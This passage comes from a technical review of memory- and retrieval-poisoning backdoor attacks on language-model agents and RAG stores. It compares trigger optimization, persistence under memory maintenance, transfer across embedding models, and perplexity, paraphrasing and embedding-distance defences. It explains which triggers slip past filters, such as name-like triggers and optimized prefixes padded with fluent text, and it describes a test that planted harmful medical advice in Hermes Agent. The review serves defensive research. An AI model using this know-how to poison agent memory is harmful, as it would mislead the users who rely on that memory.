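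Removing separation hurt the attack more than it hurt the agents' normal answers. Without it, benign accuracy was 91, 92 and 83 percent, compared with 93, 94 and 91 percent for the clean agents. Only the last drop, for the financial agent, is large enough to suggest that benign queries were retrieving the poisoned record.

Trigger length involves a trade-off that doesn't arise in a store that saves text verbatim. One-token triggers usually reached the memory but had too little effect on retrieval. The attack's success rate peaked at 95 percent with three tokens, then fell with four and five because the memory system paraphrased or shortened those triggers more often.

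A trigger that didn't resemble a name succeeded about 68 percent of the time, and triggers that resembled locations, people or organizations all did better. Attacks on the personal assistant without the name loss had the same success rate, so the two figures may come from the same run and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

### Does the poisoned record last?

A selective memory keeps changing after the attacker leaves. Wang and colleagues planted the record, then ran up to 40 rounds of harmless dialogue with three kinds of maintenance: merging related memories, updating them and forgetting less important ones. After 40 rounds, the attack still succeeded for 92 percent of triggered queries with merging, 95 percent with updating and 90 percent with forgetting.

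With merging, benign accuracy fell from 93 percent after 10 rounds to 81 percent after 40. Wang and colleagues attribute this to summaries that lose or invent details. That is plausible, but the results don't include a clean agent after 40 rounds, so the poisoned record might have contributed. Forty rounds is also a short test for an assistant that someone uses every day for months.

### The Hermes Agent test

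Wang and colleagues also attacked Hermes Agent, an open-source assistant with long-term memory. They presented a harmful medical recommendation, together with the trigger, as the user's personal preference. Then, in a new session, they asked medical questions that contained the trigger. The last column of the table gives results from the earlier test of seven language models, in which a separate system wrote the memories. All figures are percentages.

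| Language model | Stored in Hermes | End-to-end success in Hermes | End-to-end success with a separate memory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 100 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 96 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88 | 84 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 83 | 71 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 12 | 88 |

In Hermes, the model also decides what to store, and Claude stored the planted text in only 20 percent of attempts. When Claude only answered from memories that another system had written, the attack succeeded 88 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training may help a model more when it decides what to remember than when it answers from memory.

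The comparison shows that the same model can be easy to attack in one system and hard to attack in another. It can't show that the storage decision caused the difference, because the agent, its memory design and its instructions also changed. Letting the model control storage doesn't by itself protect an agent, since the attack worked better for both Qwen3-max and Kimi K2.5 in Hermes than in the other test.

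Claude may also save less of what users tell it, whether harmful or not. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit. A test with harmless preferences would show whether Claude was rejecting the poison or saving less in general. Another useful test would keep the agent fixed and have Claude write the memories while another model answers, then swap their roles.

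Storage may not be the whole explanation. If all the successful attacks on Claude in Hermes came from stored records, the attack worked in about 60 percent of the cases where storage succeeded, compared with about 97 percent of the cases in the other test where the poisoned record ranked first. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts in Hermes, so the 60 percent could be based on very few cases.

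Claude's resistance here also doesn't mean it resists memory poisoning in general. *Hidden in Memory* reports that planted text could make Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini store false memories.

A more basic problem is that the Hermes test may not involve retrieval. According to *Persistent Memory*, Nous Research's documentation for the assistant, Hermes loads its entire built-in memory, two short files, into the prompt at the start of each session and doesn't search it by similarity. A poisoned entry would therefore be in the prompt for every question, with or without the trigger. The trigger could still affect the answer, but it would work much as it does in BadChain, where the model recognizes it in the prompt.

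Hermes can also use outside memory systems, including Mem0, and Wang and colleagues don't specify which memory they tested. They don't report a retrieval rate or benign accuracy for Hermes. The test is good evidence that planted text can carry over to a new session in a real agent, but it doesn't establish that the agent had a retrieval backdoor.

### Other memory attacks of 2026

Tian and colleagues instead used a topic as the trigger in InjecMEM. Their main target, MemoryOS, groups conversations by topic using both embeddings and keywords, so they filled the first part of the planted text with terms typical of the topic rather than optimizing it for one encoder. They used gradients only for the second part, a command that has to work on the language model wherever it appears in a long prompt.

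On MemoryOS, the agent retrieved the planted record for 46.5 percent of queries on the topic and gave the attacker's output in 76.6 percent of those cases, an end-to-end rate of 35.6 percent. On MemGPT, the end-to-end rate was 18.1 percent. Tian and colleagues designed the attack mainly for memories that keep the original text and leave systems that rewrite it heavily to future work.

The retrieval rate of their planted record also fell faster than MemPoison's. The agent retrieved it for 61.4 percent of the first queries on the topic, but for only 35.4 percent on average over the first 50. Each new conversation on the topic adds a benign record that competes with the poisoned one for retrieval, while few benign records compete with one tied to an optimized trigger.

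Yang and colleagues offer some independent evidence that attackers can adapt to selective memory. When a language model revised their trigger-free instruction using feedback from trial runs, the share of Mem0 runs that kept some trace of it rose from 60.75 to 77.42 percent, and the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted rose from 7.9 to 21.0 percent.

They also cite a different work called *MemPoison*, a July 2026 benchmark by Gao and colleagues. Gao and colleagues found that filters applied at storage can admit records that become harmful only when the agent retrieves them together or when a later trigger appears.

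## Whether triggers carry over to other embedding models

An attacker has to know which embedding model the target uses before fitting a trigger or passage to that model, and many operators don't disclose it. If the attacker guesses wrong, the attack has to transfer from the guessed model to the real one to work.

Attackers can sometimes guess easily which encoder a store uses. OpenWebUI, a popular chat application, uses a free encoder called MiniLM by default. Ben-Tov and Sharif took ten passages that they had fitted to MiniLM for an earlier experiment and scattered them through the text of a Harry Potter novel. They then asked OpenWebUI 20 questions about Harry Potter. It retrieved at least one of the passages for 65 percent of the questions and gave a negative answer to 35 percent. The store was new and the application had cut the text into chunks, but the encoder was the one the passages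 had been fitted to.

Transfer matters most when the attacker can't identify the embedding model. An attacker who knows the model may not need transfer, even without its weights. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) fitted a short prefix to one query at a time using only the embeddings that an online service returned. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, this cost about 21 cents per query.

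### AgentPoison's transfer tests

Chen and colleagues optimized triggers on five encoders with public weights and tested each trigger on the other four. They also tested the triggers on OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which is available only as an online service. They ran these tests for all three agents and measured benign accuracy as well as retrieval.

AgentPoison reports that triggers generally transferred well, even to ada-002, and transferred better between encoders trained in the same way. DPR, ANCE and BGE were trained contrastively, while REALM and ORQA were trained end to end with a language model.

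Chen and colleagues explain the transfer by saying that an optimized trigger sends queries to a region with an unusual meaning, which should also be unusual for other encoders trained on similar data. But their comparison doesn't separate the effect of similar data from that of similar training methods. For the driving agent's main tests, they trained both encoders on the same driving records. If they did so for the transfer test too, the encoders may have agreed more than two unrelated products would. They couldn't have trained ada-002 on those records, so the ada-002 result is better evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar model.

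### Passages fitted to one encoder

Passages transfer much less reliably. Li and colleagues used HotFlip to make sets of 10 and 50 passages for each of seven retrievers, then searched the poisoned Natural Questions store with the other retrievers. An attack on a query counted as successful if at least one passage reached the top 20. Most transfer rates were 0.0 percent with both the original code and their faster version, and the pattern was the same on MS MARCO. The seven retrievers included DPR and ANCE, which were both trained contrastively, so contrastive training alone is not enough to make passages transfer between two encoders.

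Li and colleagues suspect that HotFlip relies too heavily on the gradients of the encoder it attacks. The DIGA attack is a partial test of this because it uses no gradients. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens*, built DIGA on the observations that word order has little effect on encoders and that a few words account for most of a text's similarity to a query. DIGA starts with words likely to affect similarity and repeatedly recombines the best passages.

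The team fitted 50 passages to an encoder called GTR and tested them on other retrievers. It also tested Vec2Text, a trained model that turns embeddings back into text. The table shows the percentage of queries for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20. BM25 is a standard keyword search method.

| Method | GTR, the encoder attacked | ANCE | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 71.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
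| Vec2Text | 38.7 | 9.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| DIGA | 44.3 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |

HotFlip did best against GTR and failed completely on every other retriever, which fits Li and colleagues' explanation. The other two methods did only slightly better elsewhere, even though the store was a medical collection of only about 3,600 documents and planted passages made up 1.4 percent of it. The DIGA paper calls the transfer to keyword search "excellent", but the 2.9 percent result is only about nine of the 323 queries.

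Using the stronger attack in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif found that transfer among nine encoders was usually limited but did occur within model families. Passages carried over between Contriever and its further-trained version, between two encoders built on the same pretrained model, and between E5 and Arctic, which started from E5. Some of these related models use different similarity measures, so shared ancestry seems to matter more than the choice of measure. Phantom's limited transfer from Contriever fits the same pattern.

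Passages also transferred less well when they targeted all kinds of queries than when they targeted queries on one subject. None of these attacks were designed to produce transferable passages, so an attacker who optimized a passage for several encoders at once might do better.

### Text fitted to OpenAI's embeddings

The clearest exception comes from Chang and colleagues, who tested transfer among eight models on about 58,000 financial documents. They planted one text for each of 100 queries and counted it as a success if it ranked in the top five results. Text fitted to OpenAI's model succeeded 74 percent of the time on average, and more than 60 percent of the time on seven of the eight models. The average apparently includes OpenAI's own model, but without that model it would still be about 70 percent.

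In the other direction, text fitted to the smallest Qwen3 model reached the top five in only 10 percent of cases with OpenAI's model, although it transferred well to other Qwen models. A single transfer rate for a pair of models can therefore be misleading, because the rate may depend on which model the attacker started with.

Chang and colleagues don't explain this asymmetry, but their other tests suggest a possible reason. OpenAI's model was unusually sensitive to where the prefix's tokens appeared. When they moved a prefix fitted to that model further into the text, retrieval fell from 80 percent to almost zero, and when they scattered the prefix's tokens, it fell to 6 percent. Most of the other models still retrieved the text more than 80 percent of the time after scattering. Perhaps a prefix that works on the more sensitive model has to resemble the query in ways that other models also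 detect.

The exception was Contriever, where the OpenAI text did poorly. Contriever is the easiest target for many direct attacks because they exploit its long vectors under dot-product scoring. Chang and colleagues ranked texts by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. An encoder that is vulnerable to direct attack therefore isn't necessarily an easy target for text fitted to another model.

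### Does the shared string explain the difference?

In AgentPoison, the query and the planted record both contain the trigger, so they still share that string when a different encoder embeds them. A passage fitted to one encoder may share nothing with the query except a nearby position in that encoder's embedding space. This could explain why triggers transfer better than such passages, but it is an inference that these papers were not designed to test.

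A simplified model shows how it could work. Suppose an encoder adds up the contributions of a text's parts. The query's ordinary content contributes a vector of length 1, and the trigger contributes one of length w at right angles to it. The planted record has unrelated content and the same trigger. The cosine between query and planted record is then

w² / (1 + w²)

If a benign record without the trigger has a cosine of c with the original query, its cosine with the triggered query is

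c / √(1 + w²)

For a benign record with c = 0.8, the results are:

| Weight of the trigger, w | Cosine with the planted record | Cosine with the benign record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.36 |

The planted record ranks first once w exceeds about 1.09. So the shared string always creates some similarity, but it decides the ranking only if the new encoder gives the trigger enough weight.

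Chen and colleagues' main results include two attacks that serve as controls because their triggers were not optimized for retrieval, BadChain and GCG. The table shows how often, in percent, every retrieved record was poisoned, averaged over the two language models.

| Agent and encoder | BadChain | GCG | AgentPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, contrastive | 43 | 16 | 79 |
| Driving, end-to-end | 36 | 23 | 83 |
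| Question answering, contrastive | 47 | 38 | 62 |
| Question answering, end-to-end | 2 | 19 | 66 |
| Health records, contrastive | 21 | 13 | 99 |
| Health records, end-to-end | 14 | 11 | 97 |

Planted records make up 0.3 percent of the store or less, so a query would almost never retrieve only planted records by chance. A shared string can therefore account for much of the retrieval even without being fitted to an encoder, but its effect varies widely. BadChain doesn't use the encoder to choose its phrase, and in question answering its rate was 47 percent with one encoder and 2 percent with the other.

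BadChain's phrase, which is not optimized, retrieves only poisoned records in about 40 percent of driving tests, so a similar score for an AgentPoison trigger after a change of encoder would be weak evidence that its optimization had partly transferred. Chen and colleagues also compared AgentPoison with random triggers while varying the number of planted records and trigger tokens. Measuring transfer would require comparing random and optimized triggers under the same change of encoder.

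Planted text shares the most with a query when it copies the whole query. Ben-Tov and Sharif filled the planted text with the target query, without fitting it to any encoder, and it ranked in the top ten for 31 to 96 percent of queries, depending on the encoder. When the attacker knew only the subject of the queries, the same method succeeded for about 1 percent. Shared text helps across encoders, but the attacker has to know the query or be able to insert text into it.

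This may also explain the results for OpenAI's model. Chang and colleagues fitted each text to a single known query, so it could include words or meanings from that query, while HotFlip's passages had to work for thousands of unrelated queries. The shared trigger is only part of the explanation, because the attacks also differ in how much of the query the attacker knows.

Another part of the explanation may be that it is easier to push a text away from its usual neighbours than to bring it close to a chosen target. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, add tokens to a document to hide it from search. They fit the tokens to one language-model retriever and report that the same tokens work on others, without access to those models or to users' queries. Moving a document in any of many directions can take it away from its topic, whereas a poisoned passage has to end up near particular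 queries. AgentPoison's uniqueness loss resembles the hiding attack because it moves a query away from benign records. The query is then drawn to the planted record because both contain the trigger.

*Someone Hid It!* argues from theory that triggers transfer because good encoders group texts by topic. It assumes that if the added tokens push a document outside its topic in one encoder, the document will be off-topic in every other encoder too, which is close to assuming that the attack transfers. The supporting tests used ordinary texts on 24 topics, and text optimized to fool one encoder may not behave like ordinary text in another. Chen and colleagues' explanation has the same gap, because a region that is unusual in one encoder needn't be unusual in another.

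### Anisotropy and hubness

Encoders also differ in how easy they are to attack directly, and the shape of the embedding space may be one reason. In an isotropic space, embeddings point in all directions about equally often. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. In an anisotropic space, embeddings fall within a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity.

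A hub is a vector that is close to an unusually large number of others, and hubness is the tendency of a space to contain such vectors. Anisotropy makes hubs easier to find. If all vectors have length 1 and the average cosine between two of them is a, their mean has length √a, and a text whose vector points in the direction of the mean has an average cosine of √a with them. This is 0.8 for a = 0.64 but only 0.1 for a = 0.01. A hub still has to outrank the real matches for a query, but its cosine with the query starts much closer to theirs when a is high.

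Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that anisotropic encoders are easier to attack for this reason. The table covers seven encoders that rank by cosine. The first column of figures gives the average cosine between a query and an unrelated statement, a rough sign of anisotropy. The next column gives the percentage of queries on a chosen subject for which at least one of ten fitted passages reached the top ten. The last column comes from a simulated attack on all kinds of queries, which placed 100 vectors at the centres of query clusters without finding texts for them.

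| Encoder | Cosine with an unrelated statement | Ten fitted passages, % | Simulated vectors, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.685 | 70.4 | 47.1 |
| GTR-T5 | 0.397 | 45.0 | 11.5 |
| GTE-ModernBERT | 0.373 | 53.5 | – |
| Stella | 0.196 | 20.3 | – |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 0.6B | 0.132 | 43.0 | – |
| MiniLM | 0.016 | 37.9 | 1.3 |
| An MPNet encoder | 0.001 | 26.5 | 1.1 |

The simulation is the more convincing evidence because its results don't depend on how easily the attacker can find suitable text. The same number of ideally placed vectors reached 47.1 percent of queries in E5's embedding space but only 1.3 percent in MiniLM's.

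*MemPoison* tested its trigger attack on eight embedding models and linked vulnerability to anisotropy. With only eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to pass the usual 5 percent significance test, and a measured correlation of 0.8 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.96. Models from the same family are also not independent, so the effective sample size may be smaller than eight.

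Across all seven encoders in the table, the correlation between the first two columns of figures is 0.82. Without E5 it falls to 0.58, which is too weak to distinguish from no relationship with only six encoders. Stella is more anisotropic than MiniLM by this measure but was harder to attack.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that anisotropy causes the weakness, because the encoders also differ in size, training data and design. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave the question of causation to future work. A better test would be to train the same encoder with and without a loss term that spreads out its embeddings, then attack both versions.

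The mechanism may also be different for triggers. A passage meant to be retrieved for every query benefits from a hub near the center of most embeddings, while AgentPoison and MemPoison target a region away from most embeddings. Embeddings clustering together could help these two attacks by leaving more of the space empty, but hubness doesn't explain success that comes from using that empty space.

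### Newer models, keyword search and rerankers

Direct attacks can also work on newer and larger embedding models. Chang and colleagues achieved near-perfect retrieval on models with up to 8 billion parameters and on commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba Cloud. Ben-Tov and Sharif describe Qwen3 and GTE-ModernBERT as about as vulnerable as the average older encoder, which slightly overstates their attack's success on the two newer models. Its success rate averaged about 64 percent on the nine older encoders, or 54 percent without the two versions of Contriever. GTE-ModernBERT was about as vulnerable as the average only if Contriever is left out, and Qwen3 was somewhat more resistant.

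Transfer to newer embedding models is less well understood. Chang and colleagues show that text fitted to a known query can transfer well to them. Chen and colleagues did not test transfer to any of these models, so their success with ada-002 is weak evidence of how an AgentPoison trigger would perform against, for example, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 encoder.

Many systems use hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keyword matching. The DIGA results suggest that this would weaken most fitted passages, since almost none of them ranked well under BM25. A shared trigger might have the opposite effect. BM25 gives a rare word much more weight than a common one, roughly in proportion to

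log(N / n)

where N is the number of records and n is the number that contain the word. In a store of 10,000 records, a word found only in four planted records has a weight of 7.8, while a word found in half the records has a weight of 0.7. If a trigger consists of words that are rare in the store, keyword search could therefore pull the planted records up more strongly than the encoder does.

InjecMEM partly succeeded against MemoryOS, which suggests that an attack can work when retrieval combines embeddings and keywords. But that attack used ordinary vocabulary, so the result doesn't show whether an optimized trigger would also work.

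A reranker is a second model that reads the query together with each retrieved record and reorders the records. It might give a low score to a jumble of words that the encoder ranked highly, but it might still score a record as relevant if the record shares a trigger with the query. AgentPoison's driving agent also picks among its retrieved records, but the strict retrieval rate doesn't show whether it would pick a planted record over benign ones. The passage-transfer tests measure only the first ranking. Ben-Tov and Sharif cite earlier attacks on rerankers, so adding one doesn't rule out an attack, but an attacker who knows neither model would need the same text to work on both.

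## Filtering by perplexity and rewriting

An optimized trigger is an unusual string of words, so an operator can try to catch or break it without knowing which encoder the attacker used. A perplexity filter uses a language model to score how unpredictable each text is and rejects any text that scores above a set limit. Paraphrasing uses a language model to reword the text, to try to remove the exact trigger while keeping the meaning.

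Both defences can act on queries, stored records or both, and this choice explains much of the disagreement between published results. In the AgentPoison paper's 2024 tests on the driving agent, the attack largely withstood both defences, but in a 2026 test each defence reduced its success to zero.

### Defending only the query

Chen and colleagues tested perplexity filtering and paraphrasing on queries but not on stored records. On the driving agent, AgentPoison's end-to-end success rate was 56.8 percent undefended, 50.0 percent with paraphrasing, and 47.2 percent with the filter. The filter was more effective against GCG, whose triggers are strings of unrelated tokens, and cut its success rate from 37.8 to 4.6 percent. BadChain, which uses rare but readable phrases, succeeded almost as often with the filter as without it.

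This is fairly good evidence that AgentPoison's driving trigger looks normal inside a query, which the coherence loss is meant to achieve. It doesn't show whether the planted records look normal.

Paraphrasing did far better on the healthcare agent. The table gives AgentPoison's success rates in percent.

| Agent | Retrieval, original queries | Retrieval, reworded queries | End-to-end, original queries | End-to-end, reworded queries |
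|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 80.0 | 78.4 | 56.8 | 50.0 |
| Question answering | 65.5 | 94.4 | 58.6 | 62.0 |
| Health records | 98.9 | 34.0 | 58.3 | 17.0 |

The healthcare result appears only in the paper's appendix. The main text calls the attack resilient to both defences but reports results only for the other two agents. The question-answering figures have the same problem as that agent's altered-trigger tests, since they show retrieval rising by 29 points under a defence, which shouldn't happen.

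The attack's retrieval success on the healthcare agent fell much less when GPT-3.5 reworded only the trigger than when it reworded the whole query. This is probably because it had to replace the trigger with something in the first case, but could leave out the trigger's two unrelated words in the second. The driving agent's trigger resembles a clumsy safety instruction, so a model that tries to preserve meaning would probably keep most of it.

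With the paraphrasing defence, these agents' benign accuracy was 92.0 percent for driving and 75.1 percent for health records, both slightly higher than without it.

Zhang and colleagues also paraphrased only the queries, in a RAG system that stores text verbatim. On Natural Questions, this cut AgentPoison's success rate from 99 to 48 percent. They concluded overall that paraphrasing was largely ineffective, which holds for most of the other attacks but not for AgentPoison.

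AgentPoison's 48 percent success rate under this defence may overstate the attack's effect. Phantom's success rate rose from 0 to 30 percent under the same defence, although the undefended system had never retrieved its passages. The team had screened out questions that the clean system refused in their original wording, but had not screened the reworded versions. Some of these probably led to refusals even without the poison, which could also account for part of AgentPoison's 48 percent.

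### Filtering records before storage

Wang and colleagues instead filtered the records, using GPT-2 to compute each candidate record's perplexity and discarding records that scored above the limit. Each cell in the table gives the end-to-end success rate followed by benign accuracy, in percent.

| Attack | Limit 75 | Limit 100 | Limit 150 | Limit 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 0 / 75 | 0 / 79 | 17 / 81 | 39 / 89 |
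| Dong and colleagues' attack | 4 / 68 | 8 / 72 | 28 / 65 | 36 / 62 |
| MemPoison's trigger, simply joined to the payload | 0 / 72 | 19 / 75 | 55 / 84 | 59 / 88 |
| MemPoison | 40 / 71 | 66 / 78 | 87 / 85 | 88 / 86 |

The two strictest limits stopped AgentPoison completely, but MemPoison kept a success rate of 40 to 88 percent. The third row uses MemPoison's trigger, so its lower rates show how much the surrounding sentence matters. A language model assigns lower perplexity to a strange name in a coherent statement than to the same name attached to unrelated text.

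The results don't contradict Chen and colleagues' test, because the filters scored different texts. AgentPoison's coherence loss is computed on a query that contains the trigger. Wang and colleagues joined the trigger to a payload and sent both through conversation, producing text on which the loss had never been computed. In the original design, the key of a poisoned record is an ordinary task plus the trigger, which would probably score much like a triggered query. The zeros may therefore overstate how well a filter would stop an attacker who writes to the store directly.

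Wang and colleagues don't name the memory system in this test or give undefended rates for comparison. The figures suggest a store that saves text verbatim. AgentPoison's rate was 39 percent at the loosest limit, but its undefended rate never exceeded 31 percent on the three selective memories, and a filter shouldn't help an attack. On the verbatim store, its undefended rates were 43 to 72 percent. If the test used that store, the filter caused the drop to zero.

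### What a strict limit costs

A stricter perplexity limit stops more poison but also discards more benign records. In the MemPoison test, lowering the limit from 200 to 75 reduced benign accuracy from 86 to 71 percent, and the attack still succeeded 40 percent of the time. Most of the accuracy loss came below 150. An operator worried only about AgentPoison could stop at 100, but accuracy would still be about ten points lower than at 200.

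A perplexity limit that suits one system may be useless in another. A typical query containing one of Chen and colleagues' triggers has a perplexity of about 15 in driving and about 505 in healthcare. A limit of 200 would pass the driving query and reject the healthcare one, but it might also reject many normal healthcare queries.

This may explain why Zhang and colleagues got a different result from filtering stored texts. They measured perplexity with Llama 2, and filtering changed the success rate of each of the 13 attacks by at most four points, leaving AgentPoison's at 100 percent. They attribute this to the variety of sources in a large store, which makes it hard to find a perplexity limit that separates poisoned texts from benign ones. The limit they chose was too loose to have much effect, so their test doesn't show that AgentPoison's records look like normal text.

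*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) tested a GPT-2 perplexity threshold against PoisonedRAG. The threshold missed all of the original PoisonedRAG passages for Natural Questions, but only 6.2 percent of new passages generated from the same template for a medical collection. Removing the copied question from the start of the original passages made no difference, so the result depended on the collection and on the language model that wrote the poisoned passages.

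Perplexity partly distinguished the original poisoned passages from benign ones. In a random pair of one poisoned and one benign passage, the poisoned one would have the higher perplexity about 77 percent of the time. That is well above chance, but an operator has to choose a cutoff, and the cutoff in this test caught none of the poisoned passages. A paper that reports only how well perplexity ranks texts can therefore make the defence look more useful than it is.

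A defence can avoid choosing a limit by removing the retrieved passage with the highest perplexity. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) uses this rule as a baseline and notes that such defences often have high false positive rates. The rule always removes one passage, so it discards a benign one when there is no attack. If all five retrieved passages are poisoned, as in the benchmark's AgentPoison test, four remain.

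### Paraphrasing both queries and records

Wang and colleagues also reworded every record before storage and every query before retrieval. AgentPoison's success rate was zero with all four paraphrasing models they tried. The table gives the other attacks' end-to-end success rates and MemPoison's benign accuracy, in percent.

| Paraphrasing model | Trigger simply joined to the payload | Dong and colleagues' attack | MemPoison | Benign accuracy with MemPoison |
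|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 30 | 89 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 29 | 87 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 29 | 77 | 77 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 27 | 77 | 80 |

The simplified encoder from the discussion of transfer shows why rewording both sides does more damage. Suppose the trigger contributes a vector of length 2 to both the query and the planted record. Their cosine is 0.80, and the best benign record has a cosine of 0.36 with the query. Now suppose paraphrasing halves the trigger's contribution without changing its direction:

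| Text reworded | Cosine with the planted record | Cosine with the benign record |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Query only | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Query and record | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The planted record still ranks first if the operator rewords only the query, but not if the operator rewords both the query and the record. In practice, paraphrasing them separately would probably change the trigger in different ways, which would lower their similarity further.

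MemPoison's name-like trigger survives this defence too, because a paraphraser can't easily distinguish a planted name from a real one, and replacing names at random would ruin ordinary records. The attack by Dong and colleagues also remained partly effective, probably because its trigger is a term the victim's query has to include anyway.

This test also doesn't report undefended success rates. If it used Mem0 or LangMem, AgentPoison's zeros would mean little, because the attack almost never worked on them even undefended. But Dong and colleagues' attack reached 30 percent, higher than its undefended rate on any selective memory, which again suggests that the test used a verbatim store. If so, paraphrasing reduced AgentPoison's success about as much as a selective memory does.

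Rewording everything seems to reduce accuracy more than rewording only queries. Benign accuracy was 76 to 82 percent in the MemPoison runs, compared with 87 to 93 percent for the same agents on a clean verbatim store. Chen and colleagues saw no such drop on the driving and healthcare agents. Rewritten records may lose details that later questions depend on, but the difference could also arise because the two teams tested different agents.

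### Natural triggers and odd passages

A trigger that is an ordinary name or topic looks normal in a query, and any faithful paraphrase keeps it, so perplexity filtering and rewriting can do little against it. In the benchmark, paraphrasing barely changed BadRAG's success rate, which was 35 percent without it and 34 percent with it.

BadRAG and Phantom put the unusual text in the store, in the part of each passage that is fitted to the encoder. Xue and colleagues scored BadRAG's passages with GPT-2 and found them hard to tell from clean ones. They explain that the fluent text after the short fitted prefix brings the average score back to normal.

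A passage needs enough fluent text to hide an optimized prefix from a perplexity filter. Suppose a language model gives each of 20 prefix tokens a probability of 1/5,000 and each normal token 1/20. If 180 tokens of news reporting follow the prefix, the whole passage has a perplexity of about 35, not far above the 20 of normal text. If only a ten-token warning that the context is private follows it, the perplexity is about 790. BadRAG's slanted news passages should therefore be much harder to catch than its refusal passages, unless the attacker pads the refusal passages.

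A defender can undo the dilution by scoring parts of a passage separately. RAGuard, the defence in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), splits each text in two and checks both the higher of the two perplexities and the difference between them. In the news example, the first half would score about 60 and the second 20. Smaller pieces would make the prefix stand out more, but benign passages also contain short stretches of odd text, such as formulas and foreign names.

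Phantom's documents may be easier to spot than BadRAG's news passages, because the part written in normal language is often just one instruction. The benchmark results don't show whether this is true. The benchmark's filter didn't reduce either attack's success, but Phantom's passages weren't retrieved even without the filter, and BadRAG's were retrieved only some of the time. A fair test would use dot-product scoring, under which both attacks work, and report how many fitted passages the filter removes.

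None of these experiments paraphrased the stored passages of BadRAG or Phantom. Paraphrasing would probably break most of them, because a string of unrelated tokens has no meaning for a paraphraser to preserve. But the operator would have to rewrite the whole store, which can hold millions of passages, and users could no longer rely on the system to retrieve exact wording, which they may need from documents such as contracts or medical records.

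## Detecting poisoned records from their embeddings

A poisoned record must be in a particular part of the embedding space to be retrieved on demand, and its position may reveal it. Perplexity filters and paraphrasing act on a record's words, so an attacker can evade them with better wording. A detector that works on embeddings checks the record's position, which retrieval depends on.

PoisonedRAG places its records very close to the queries it targets, while AgentPoison and MemPoison place theirs far from benign records. A detector that looks for one of these signs may miss attacks that show only the other.

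### Clusters and single records

Poisoned records with the same purpose tend to lie close together in embedding space. *GuardRAG* (2026) describes a defence that retrieves extra documents, removes duplicates, groups the rest by similarity and discards suspicious groups. In 896 of 900 test cases, the poisoned documents were closer to each other than to the benign ones. In 862 cases, all the retrieved poisoned documents fell into a single group.

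This sign requires at least two poisoned documents, and a tight group isn't necessarily malicious, since correct passages about the same fact also resemble each other.

Wang and colleagues show that the embeddings of texts containing MemPoison's trigger form a compact cluster, well away from benign records, but they made that cluster by adding the trigger to 2,000 benign texts. The attack itself normally plants only one record, so the store contains a single point from that region.

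By a rough calculation, one record barely stands out. If all embeddings have length 1 and 384 dimensions, their variance averages at most 1/384, or 0.0026, per dimension. One record in 2,000, at a distance of 1 from the mean, adds about 0.0005 to the variance in its direction. A hundred such records in the same place would add about 0.05, which would be easy to detect.

A lone poisoned record can still be an outlier, but so can a benign note about a one-off event. If a detector wrongly flags 5 percent of a 2,000-record store, the operator has to search through about 100 benign records to find the poisoned one. Wang and colleagues did not test MemPoison against an embedding-based detector.

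### Distance from known clean documents

In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025) first ask why it is so easy to plant a document that will be retrieved. Their attacker creates the document by copying a question and adding any other text, such as a person's contact details. In tests of 225 combinations of medical collection, retriever, question set and added text, the planted document ranked in the top two for 58 to 100 percent of questions, depending on the combination.

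Their explanation has two parts. The first is a property they call orthogonal augmentation. If the embeddings of a question q and an added text p are roughly at right angles, then

E(q + p) ≈ E(q) + v, where v · E(q) ≈ 0

The added text moves the document's embedding in a direction roughly perpendicular to the question's embedding, so the document's dot product with the question stays about as high as the question's dot product with itself.

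Second, the real documents are not very close to the question. With Contriever, the angle between a question and its five nearest textbook passages averaged about 70 degrees. If the sideways shift is as long as the question's vector, the planted document is 45 degrees from the question, so it outranks those passages by cosine similarity as well.

This second part is less convincing for MedCPT, a retriever trained on medical searches. Its nearest passages were only 41 to 53 degrees from the question on average, yet the attack worked about as well.

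Xian and colleagues conclude that planted documents differ from clean ones in directions where clean documents vary little. Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, so they use the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a difference more heavily in directions with little normal variation:

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Σ = (1 − β) S + β (Tr(S)/d) I

Here x is the document's embedding, and μ and S are the mean and covariance of the embeddings of known clean documents. Tr(S)/d is their average variance per dimension, and I is the identity matrix.

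For example, suppose clean documents have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A document 3 units from the mean scores 1 if it lies in the first direction and 36 if it lies in the second. The β term, called shrinkage, is included because a covariance estimated from too few documents is unstable or impossible to invert. With β = 0.2, the two scores become 1.1 and 8, which reduces the contrast. In the paper's tests, raising β from 0.001 to 0.2 lowered detection only from 99 percent to between 95 and 98 percent.

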